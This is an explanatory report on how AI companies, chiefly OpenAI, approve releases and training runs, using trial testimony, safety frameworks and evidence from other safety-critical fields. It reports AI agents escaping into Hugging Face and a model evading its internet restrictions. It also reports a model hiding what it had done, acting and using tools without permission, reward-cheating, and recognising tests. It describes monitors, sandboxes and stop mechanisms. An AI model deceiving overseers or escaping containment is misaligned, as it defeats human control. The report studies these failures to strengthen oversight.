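She now has her own AI company, which competes with OpenAI. But she testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, and that she had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they were removing him. This makes it less likely that she invented the episode to damage him.

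Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. This may be the episode Murati described. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo put the claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer had to assume that the claim was true, so his answer is not evidence for it. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, which is the right way to judge a single approval.

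The table sorts the main claims by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Who supports it | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman said three GPT-4 features had safety approval when only one did | Reporters, describing what Toner found in the documents | Allegation; the documents themselves would be better evidence |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India | Microsoft, after first denying it | Admission |
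| Altman did not tell the directors about the Indian test | Reporters | Allegation |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the directors | Zilis and Toner | Sworn testimony (Zilis) and a public statement (Toner) |
| Altman misreported what the lawyers had decided | Murati | Sworn testimony |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Musk's lawyer | Allegation |

### What did the trial settle?

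Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and even have that control pass to his children. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to xAI, Musk's AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both claims about Musk's motives could be true without affecting the evidence about approvals, including how many GPT-4 features the safety panel approved and what Kwon told Murati.

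Altman can also point to the investigation that followed his dismissal and return, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the investigation gave employees no way to share information confidentially. The conclusion also doesn't settle whether he misled directors about a safety approval, because investigators could believe he had and still not think he had to go.

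After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. It did not decide who was right. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, in part because the jury "never actually ruled on the merits" (Arab News, *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late*).

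So the trial neither confirmed nor rejected the claims about safety approvals. A ruling on the merits might not have done so either, because Musk's claims concerned breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a jury could have decided those without determining what the Deployment Safety Board had approved.

The trial put some of the directors' complaints on the record under oath. Tasha McCauley, who voted with Toner to dismiss Altman, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A false statement that raises such doubts affects other decisions too, because directors must then check everything else the CEO tells them or accept that they may be approving things blindly. Part-time directors can't check very much.

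### Two emails before the escape

Unlike the directors in 2022, who lacked information, OpenAI's executives apparently received a warning in 2026. Months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during testing. New York Times reporters saw the messages, and The Straits Times republished their report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

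The report says that executives ignored the two employees, but a photo caption in it says that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. These accusations differ somewhat, because an executive who never opened the email did not know about the risk, while one who replied that the schedule came first had read the warning and chosen to continue. That reply in effect approved further testing, even if nobody called it an approval. According to the newspaper's AI-generated summary of the article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

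The emails were written before the attack, so hindsight cannot have shaped them, but journalists went looking for warnings after the agents had escaped. The executives may also have received warnings about problems that never materialised. Ignoring these two emails was reckless if they were among only five safety warnings that spring, but if there were five hundred, the company needed a better way to sort them. Either way, a clearer summary paper would not have helped if the executives understood the warning and prioritised the release date.

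Some earlier complaints concerned evidence that OpenAI may never have gathered. Jan Leike, who jointly led a team working on the control of future AI systems until he resigned in 2024, said the team had been "struggling for compute", or computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's total. Researchers who can't get computing time run fewer experiments, so approvers don't see the results those experiments would have produced. Leike did not connect his complaint to any particular release, so missing evidence is only a plausible consequence of the shortage.

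OpenAI closed his team that May and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Later that year it also dissolved a team that studied its readiness for more advanced AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of the second team, told the jury that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

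On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni used *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to appeal to three oversight bodies. Two have a direct role in approvals. The Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions at board level, and the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, reviews risk evidence and advises the company's leaders. The third was the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR.

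The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

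Wang's case involved an executive's emails, which she could access for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for dissent. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. A memo to staff two days earlier said the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns,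 according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

Some evidence supports OpenAI. All three researchers had publicly expressed alarm before, and the company had kept employing them. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees had also signed a petition for the industry to slow down, which they would hardly have done if everyone was afraid. But a company can also enforce a genuine rule selectively, against people who have become inconvenient. To judge whether OpenAI did so, an outsider would need the rules in force during the investigation, the messages at issue, and examples of how the company had treated others who did the same. The researchers say OpenAI was still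 developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it.

The dismissals could affect later approvals even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees decide whether to report a problem partly based on what they think happened to the last person who reported one. If OpenAI's staff cannot tell which conduct led to the three dismissals, cautious people will avoid anything that resembles it, including conversations with outside evaluators that the company wants them to have. The letter asks OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A published rule would help with this problem whether or not the dismissals were justified.

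### A release that OpenAI stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of what its researchers had found in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that thezvi quotes that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

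In this case, researchers got bad results, and people with the power to stop the release saw them and stopped it. This is evidence that OpenAI's approvals are not just a formality. Stopping the release also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because its rival Anthropic had just released a strong model.

The form of the evidence may have helped. Toma and Bell's side-by-side experiment would suggest that "more deceptive than the model we sell now" is easier to act on than a deception score alone. But Jain was explaining the decision to a journalist, and the document OpenAI's leaders read may have presented the evidence differently.

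The case is also an easier test than it first appears. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and Altman described the cancellation on CNBC as a "normal course" decision because users would not have been well served. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers already had a recent model. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. A harder test would be a model that customers love but specialists think is too dangerous to sell, because the people who approve releases would have to give up a good product over a risk most users would never notice.

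The decision also covered only the release. OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base model, so the bad results did not end work on it. They provide little evidence about how the company approves training runs, during which its agents had caused trouble that summer.

### Why is so much of this about OpenAI?

Musk's lawsuit made former OpenAI executives and directors answer questions under oath, and the directors' failed attempt to remove Altman gave reporters enough to write about for years. Neither event was the result of OpenAI having worse approvals than other companies. Musk sued because he had helped found and fund OpenAI.

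Suppose two AI companies each mishandle five approvals, and each mistake has a 50% chance of becoming public at the first company, which faces lawsuits and leaks, but only a 5% chance at the second. The public will almost certainly learn of at least one mistake at the first company (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%) but probably of none at the second (0.95⁵ ≈ 77%). On average, ten times as many mistakes will become public at the first company, so it will look more careless even though both are equally careless.

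There is little comparable evidence about OpenAI's rivals. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but the court heard about her experience as a safety employee at only one of the two companies. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety. The case was about OpenAI's conduct, however, so lawyers had much less reason to examine how xAI approves its own models.

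A researcher at Anthropic resigned after the Hugging Face attack and gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. Those warnings were about the whole industry, so they don't show how Anthropic approves a particular model. No former executive has described approvals at Google DeepMind or Meta to a jury, but that isn't evidence that either company handles them well. Assuming so would repeat the mistake of the students with the pruned fault tree, who gave little weight to causes they could not see.

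The evidence about OpenAI is selective too. Lawyers and journalists look for conflict, so they have no reason to write about a routine approval in which everyone read the papers and agreed. The public knows about the cancelled release partly because OpenAI chose to discuss it. OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and their findings made its failures look worse to outsiders than before. A rival that kept such records private would have a better reputation, regardless of how it handled approvals.

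## What must an AI company's approval papers contain now?

Companies that keep their approval records private may still publish the rules their approvals should follow. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. Employees and outsiders can compare a decision with the published rules, although the rules can't show what the approver read.

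OpenAI sets out its rules in several documents. Some describe what the company already does and others describe what it hopes to do, and a single verb can determine which is meant.

### Two reports for the Safety Advisory Group

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open up new routes. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

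OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how well the protections work. The group judges whether the protections reduce the risk of severe harm enough. It can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation.

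Under this system, Heron's 15% failure rate in long conversations would belong in the Safeguards Report. The group could also recommend running the missing test, an option left out of the one-page paper the chief executive received. The loosened filter is harder to handle. OpenAI promises to keep reassessing its safeguards, but somebody first has to tell the group that engineers have changed one.

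The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI said in its *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee would regularly hear from members of the safety and security teams, and that the full board would get periodic briefings. The committee and the board can also delay a release. Regular contact with the specialists matters because, in late 2022, the directors seem to have depended on what Altman told them about safety approvals. A committee that talks to the safety team can ask which of the team's recommendations the leadership has rejected. Those rejections most need oversight, and the committee will miss them if it hears only about approvals.

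OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, also made the advisory group responsible for maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies. Such a process is much easier to defend for restricting a model that is already causing harm than for releasing one sooner, so the rule should specify which decisions it covers.

These rules may soon change. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

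### How would OpenAI approve a training run?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards it for doing well. The incidents that summer had shown that a model could do damage during training or testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type.

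卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes the proposed procedure:

1. The training team writes a safety case for the run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
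4. The Safety and Security Committee and other internal overseers can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it holds up.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security hole, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The second step deals with disagreement presented as consensus. The vice-president's office at Heron could write "The safety team supports release" because no document with the objectors' names on it had to reach the chief executive. The office would find that much harder to write if the same papers had to include a dissent report and the team's reply. Companies have little evidence yet on how well such reports work for AI models.

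The fifth step would have covered the loosened filter if Heron had still been in training. The testers' results depended on the old filter, so the change undermined the case for safety. Even then, unless the engineers knew which claims in the case depended on the filter, they might not have realised that the change mattered. A safety case should therefore list the conditions that would invalidate it, in terms that the people who maintain the system will recognise.

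### Are three vetoes enough?

Suppose the papers for a training run contain signs of a fatal flaw, and each of three leaders has a 50% chance of spotting it. If they read the papers independently, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If they all rely on the same summary and it omits the flaw, the chance is close to zero, however many of them hold a veto. Multiple vetoes are most useful when the people who hold them get their information from different sources.

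The three leaders have different jobs, which should help. But thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, objects that they all come from one level of management. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, who are most likely to know about something like a loosened filter.

Giving more people a veto also leads to more mistaken vetoes. If each person independently has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking an acceptable run, three people will block about 14% of acceptable runs and ten people about 40%. A company that expects this many false alarms will be tempted to pressure whoever uses the veto. It might do better to let technical staff force a review and give fewer people the power to end a run.

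OpenAI also wants to hold leaders accountable for the quality of the safety case and the response to any incident. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese account, says this would count in their performance reviews. The effect will depend on what the reviews reward. A leader who loses a bonus whenever her team reports an incident has a reason to want fewer reports, and her staff will probably notice. A review that penalises her for concealing a problem and credits her for reporting one early would encourage reporting.

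### What goes into the safety case?

The guidelines divide the technical evidence into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training aims to make the model act as its developers intend. Containment limits what the model can reach if it misbehaves anyway, and monitoring is supposed to catch misbehaviour as it happens.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, staff and AI agents would check the training data for flawed tasks that a model can cheat on, because a model rewarded for cheating learns to cheat. Developers would use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. They would also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can later edit. If a summary omitted or weakened a warning, an investigator could then check the original record.

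Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and would block the run if recognition passed set thresholds. This affects how an approver should read almost every other result in the safety case. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. "97% safe in testing" would then be accurate, but the model might misbehave in one real task out of five. The recognition rate and the failure rate in unrecognised tests should both appear next to the headline result.

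Developers use models to generate training data and to grade other models' answers, so a misaligned model can influence its successors. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI wants its training process to make all these uses easy to identify. If they are hard to identify, someone writing a safety case could unknowingly leave out a problem that came from a model they had never worked on.

thezvi thinks that full implementation would be a large improvement on current practice but would still not amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the guidelines' reliance on lists of risks. The fault-tree experiments give some support to this worry. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. An approver who hears only about successful escapes learns how good the sandbox is, but very little about how often the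 model tries to get out.

### Which rules are in force?

In September, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It also said it was already putting its recommendations into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes more of the process as established. The table shows how firmly the company has committed to each part.

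| Practice | Status according to OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, or from there to release | Required (November) |
| Frontier training without live internet access | The "responsible approach", after a restructuring of research systems (November) |
| Safety cases | Introduced as a process (November); full rigour is a goal (September) |
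| Dissent reports, individual vetoes and plans to pause | Recommended, with implementation under way (September) |
| Review of these decisions with the Safety Advisory Group | "May" happen (November) |
| Oversight of them by the Safety and Security Committee | "May" happen (November) |

"May" is a weak word for the last two rows. It could mean that minor decisions do not need to go to the advisory group, but a team that wants to avoid the group could also argue that its decision was minor. A rule that named the decisions that must go to the group, such as starting any run larger than the last one, would make that argument harder.

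The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or release, according to The Indian Express. Heron's chief executive was approving a release, so the guidelines would not have required anyone to write her a dissent report. The November statement does require a safety review for a release, but a company can hold one without writing a case against release or giving its head of safety a veto.

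Internal deployment deserves as much attention as release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's employees can give models access to the wider internet, the company's code, its internal infrastructure and Slack. OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. An approver at this stage should learn which systems a model can reach, because access to the company's code makes the same model more dangerous.

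IT之家 says that OpenAI's new control system halts further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But staff first have up to 30 minutes to check a top-priority alarm, so an unresolved one could leave a model running for over half an hour. A safety case that mentioned only the 35 seconds would mislead an approver about how long a misbehaving model can keep working.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI will accept delays. After one of its models got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to the November statement, it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both cases show that OpenAI can stop, but not whether anyone wrote a dissent report or used a veto.

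On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the industry adopt shared standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new capability threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's own approvers do not yet have to follow the proposal.

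### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Naming two people, rather than "leadership," makes it clear who accepted the risk.

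Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3 relies on Risk Reports about the company's models and on a published roadmap of safety work. An approver who relies on a periodic report also needs to know what has changed since it was finished.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to requiring a safety case for release. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels needs a safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate before general release. The company extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. It names several internal councils that might conduct such reviews, but no individual who has to sign.

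The table compares the three companies. Because Anthropic has since replaced its 2025 rules, that column is useful mainly for comparison.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 rules) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required contents | Capabilities and safeguards reports; safety cases for training, as a goal | Capability and safeguards reports | Safety case for each critical capability level reached |
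| Recorded dissent | Dissent report and reply, for training runs | Comments from internal and outside experts | No separate case against release |
| Approver | Leadership; for training runs, three senior leaders with vetoes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Board's role | A committee oversees decisions and can delay releases | Receives the decision, as does the Trust | Unspecified |
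| Urgent route | Fast track in the 2023 version; plan to pause training | Plans for pausing training and for security incidents | No fast track |
| Training and release | Critical models need safeguards during development, High ones before release | Safeguards depend on capability, with separate standards for security and deployment | Tests during development; safety case before release and some internal use |

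None of the three has a rule that would have stopped Heron's chief executive from approving the paper on her phone. The rules mainly cover what a company must write and who decides. They contain much less about whether the approver must read more than the summary paper, or talk to the people who wrote it, before signing.

### What can outside assessors add?

An outside assessor can look for evidence that the staff who wrote a briefing left out, and does not depend on their manager for promotion. Altman said on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving such assessors more access, KJZZ reported. On 9 October, almost four weeks later, OpenAI's research leaders said they were still finalising the contracts and were committed to "embedding external assessors", according to their statement in Financial Express.

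How much an assessor can find depends on the access she is given. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 records of agent runs contain serious misbehaviour. If the assessor reads 100 records chosen at random, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 100, it can leave out all ten, and she will truthfully report that she read 100 records and found no serious misbehaviour. To interpret her report, an approver needs to know who chose the records as well as how many she read.

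An assessor who works inside the company could ask for another hundred records or follow up an engineer's remark at lunch. She is also more likely to hear about changes such as the loosened filter. But she might become friendly with the people she is assessing, and she will depend on the company for continued access. A fixed contract that the company cannot end over an unwelcome finding would reduce that dependence.

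Contracts also have to specify what the company may remove before publication. Some redactions are reasonable, because a detailed account of how Heron's safeguards failed would help attackers. A visible redaction does less harm than a silent deletion, because readers know that something is missing. The company could also state the reason for each redaction. None of this justifies redacting the approver's copy. The assessor should be able to send that copy directly to the board, so that no manager can summarise it first.

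The assessor also has more influence if she can publish her main conclusion without the company's consent, because an executive who ignores it will have to explain why. If the company controls publication, her findings may have no more force than an internal memo. The September guidelines include some promises of this kind about serious incidents. 卜 reports that OpenAI would publish its conclusions and the changes it had made once an investigation ended, and that employees could request the original records during the investigation.

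Assessors would also find it easier to spot omissions if every developer had to answer the same questions, and a standard list of contents would help approvers do the same. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### What does the law require?

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to publish or report something. A few provisions reach further into how a company makes its decisions.

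In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state when that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. Heron's one-page paper contained none of this. A regulator may therefore get a better account of a release than the person who approved it, unless the company gives both the same document.

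California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. These developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

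SB 53 also requires a large developer to let employees report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. One of Heron's two objectors could have used this process to reach the board without going through management. But if reports are shared only once a quarter, an objection might not reach directors before a release on Monday, and they might get only a brief description of it.

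New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the fuller one that the European code requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. An outsider who wants to know what the Safety Advisory Group should receive will therefore learn more from the Preparedness Framework than from the Frontier Governance Framework.

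OpenAI has also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed its restructuring in 2025. These commitments kept the company's nonprofit parent in control of safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, argues that they cover the decisions that preceded and followed the Hugging Face attack, such as whether to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume training it. If the coalition is right, the nonprofit's board can be answerable for approving a training run as well as a release. The coalition has an interest in reading the commitments broadly, and neither attorney general has to accept its interpretation.

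Courts could impose stricter terms. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general requested an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its guardrails. Such an order would give an outsider a veto, which none of the companies' own rules do. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

### How do independent researchers score the frameworks?

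Independent researchers have scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. They published the reasoning behind each score, along with suggestions for improvement. The criteria cover how developers identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process.

The governance criteria are the most relevant to approvals. They include whether a framework names a person responsible for each risk, sets out how the company decides to go ahead or stop, and assigns someone to challenge management. Others cover internal and external audit, board reporting, and whether employees can speak up safely.

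In December 2025 the twelve frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could reach only 52% even by adopting all the best practices already present in those frameworks. The most common gaps included the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk and of a capability level at which development would pause.

The first of these gaps affects every approval. Nobody can test the claim that "residual risk is low" if the company has never said how much risk is too much. If Heron's company had set a limit of, say, one successful attack in 50 attempts of any type, the chief executive could have compared that limit with the 9 successes in 60 attempts for long conversations.

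OpenAI's September guidelines came after these scores, and its dissent reports and vetoes would presumably raise its governance score. But the researchers scored what companies had written, so a company could raise its score by publishing a rule that its staff then ignored, while one with careful but unpublished procedures would score badly.

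## Which safeguards could improve approvals of AI releases and training runs?

A company can follow its published rules and still give an approver a page like the one Heron's chief executive read. Five safeguards could make this less likely, but AI companies have barely tested them, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, psychology laboratories and NASA. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague there who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

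| Safeguard | Omission it addresses best | Main evidence | Tested in AI companies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required fields | Evidence that nobody gathered, or that appears only in an annex | Hospital studies, with mixed results | No published test |
| Organised dissent | Disagreement presented as consensus | Laboratory experiments and NASA's experience | OpenAI recommends it but has published no results |
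| Imagining failure in advance | Evidence that nobody gathered | A few laboratory studies | No published test |
| Direct access to evidence and specialists | Evidence that the author knew about and left out | Outside reviews at OpenAI | Partly, with outside researchers instead of approvers |
| Rules for out-of-session approval | Any of the four, if approvers use the time to ask questions | Company law and practice, but no experiments | No published test |

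### Do required fields work?

Hospital doctors also depend on other people's summaries. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that a doctor who takes over for the night looks after many patients she has never met, with less supervision than during the day. I-PASS, a standard format for these handovers, covers how ill the patient is, a summary, a to-do list, and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back so her colleague can hear what she has missed.

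Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS, a format for patient handovers, in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada, and published the results in 2014. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. Handovers took no longer than before. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests the hospitals had not simply become safer for other reasons. But the doctors also received training and feedback on their handovers, so the format may explain only part of the improvement.

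These doctors were trainees, and a vice-president is probably more like an experienced physician. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* argues that researchers still need to study whether more experienced physicians keep using the format. Better handovers do not always lead to measurably better results. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handovers. After 18 months, eight of the nine elements tracked were still notably better than before, but there was no statistically significant change in readmissions or several complications.

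The evidence on surgical checklists is more mixed. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world adopted a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. *Surgical checklists* gives the relative falls as 47% for deaths and 36% for complications. David Urbach and colleagues then compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after the hospitals adopted checklists. Deaths fell by only 8.5%, as *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes, and the fall was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a fall of about 20% to a slight rise, well short of the 47% fall in the earlier study.

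Results elsewhere fall between these two. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study of a checklist that was part of a wider national safety programme. Deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6%, with no similar improvement among other patients. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found the mixed results its title describes.

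Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation. Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt, or other changes at the eight hospitals may have contributed to the 2009 result. Either way, an AI company should not expect much from simply ordering people to fill in a form.

A form can still make some omissions harder. A required field called "tests not run" would have made Heron's manager mention the tools or write something false. Software could block the paper from being sent until the field was filled in. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. However, software could not check whether an answer of "none" was true. The lead specialist also could not have reported the loosened filter, because she did not know about it, so the engineer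 responsible for the filter should complete the field for changes since testing.

### Is an appointed critic as good as a real one?

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against a proposal. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than those who received only an expert's recommendation. Groups can also have two sides develop opposing plans, a method called dialectical inquiry. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

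The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters if a critic is sincere. In an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, though participants thought they were reading one another's. Some read a dissenter who apparently believed in a higher payment, and others read a dissenter the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Both dissenters used the same words, but people who read the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

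Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with several kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to agree with the position she had to argue. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

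Together, the experiments suggest that an appointed critic is better than none but worse than a sincere one. Heron's company already had two sincere critics, so it only needed to let one of them write to the chief executive. A company that requires dissent reports, as OpenAI has recommended for training runs, should first offer the job to someone who sincerely objects and appoint a critic only if nobody does.

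The critic also needs protection from the people who want to go ahead. After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs, to control exceptions to technical requirements. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the next shuttle launch because foam might come loose from part of the fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials accepted this.

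The shuttle's safe return does not prove that Griffin was right. But he knew who objected and why, and he took responsibility for the risk himself, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch. An independent adviser helps only if they look at the evidence, which the Nimrod's adviser did not do.

### Imagining that the release has failed

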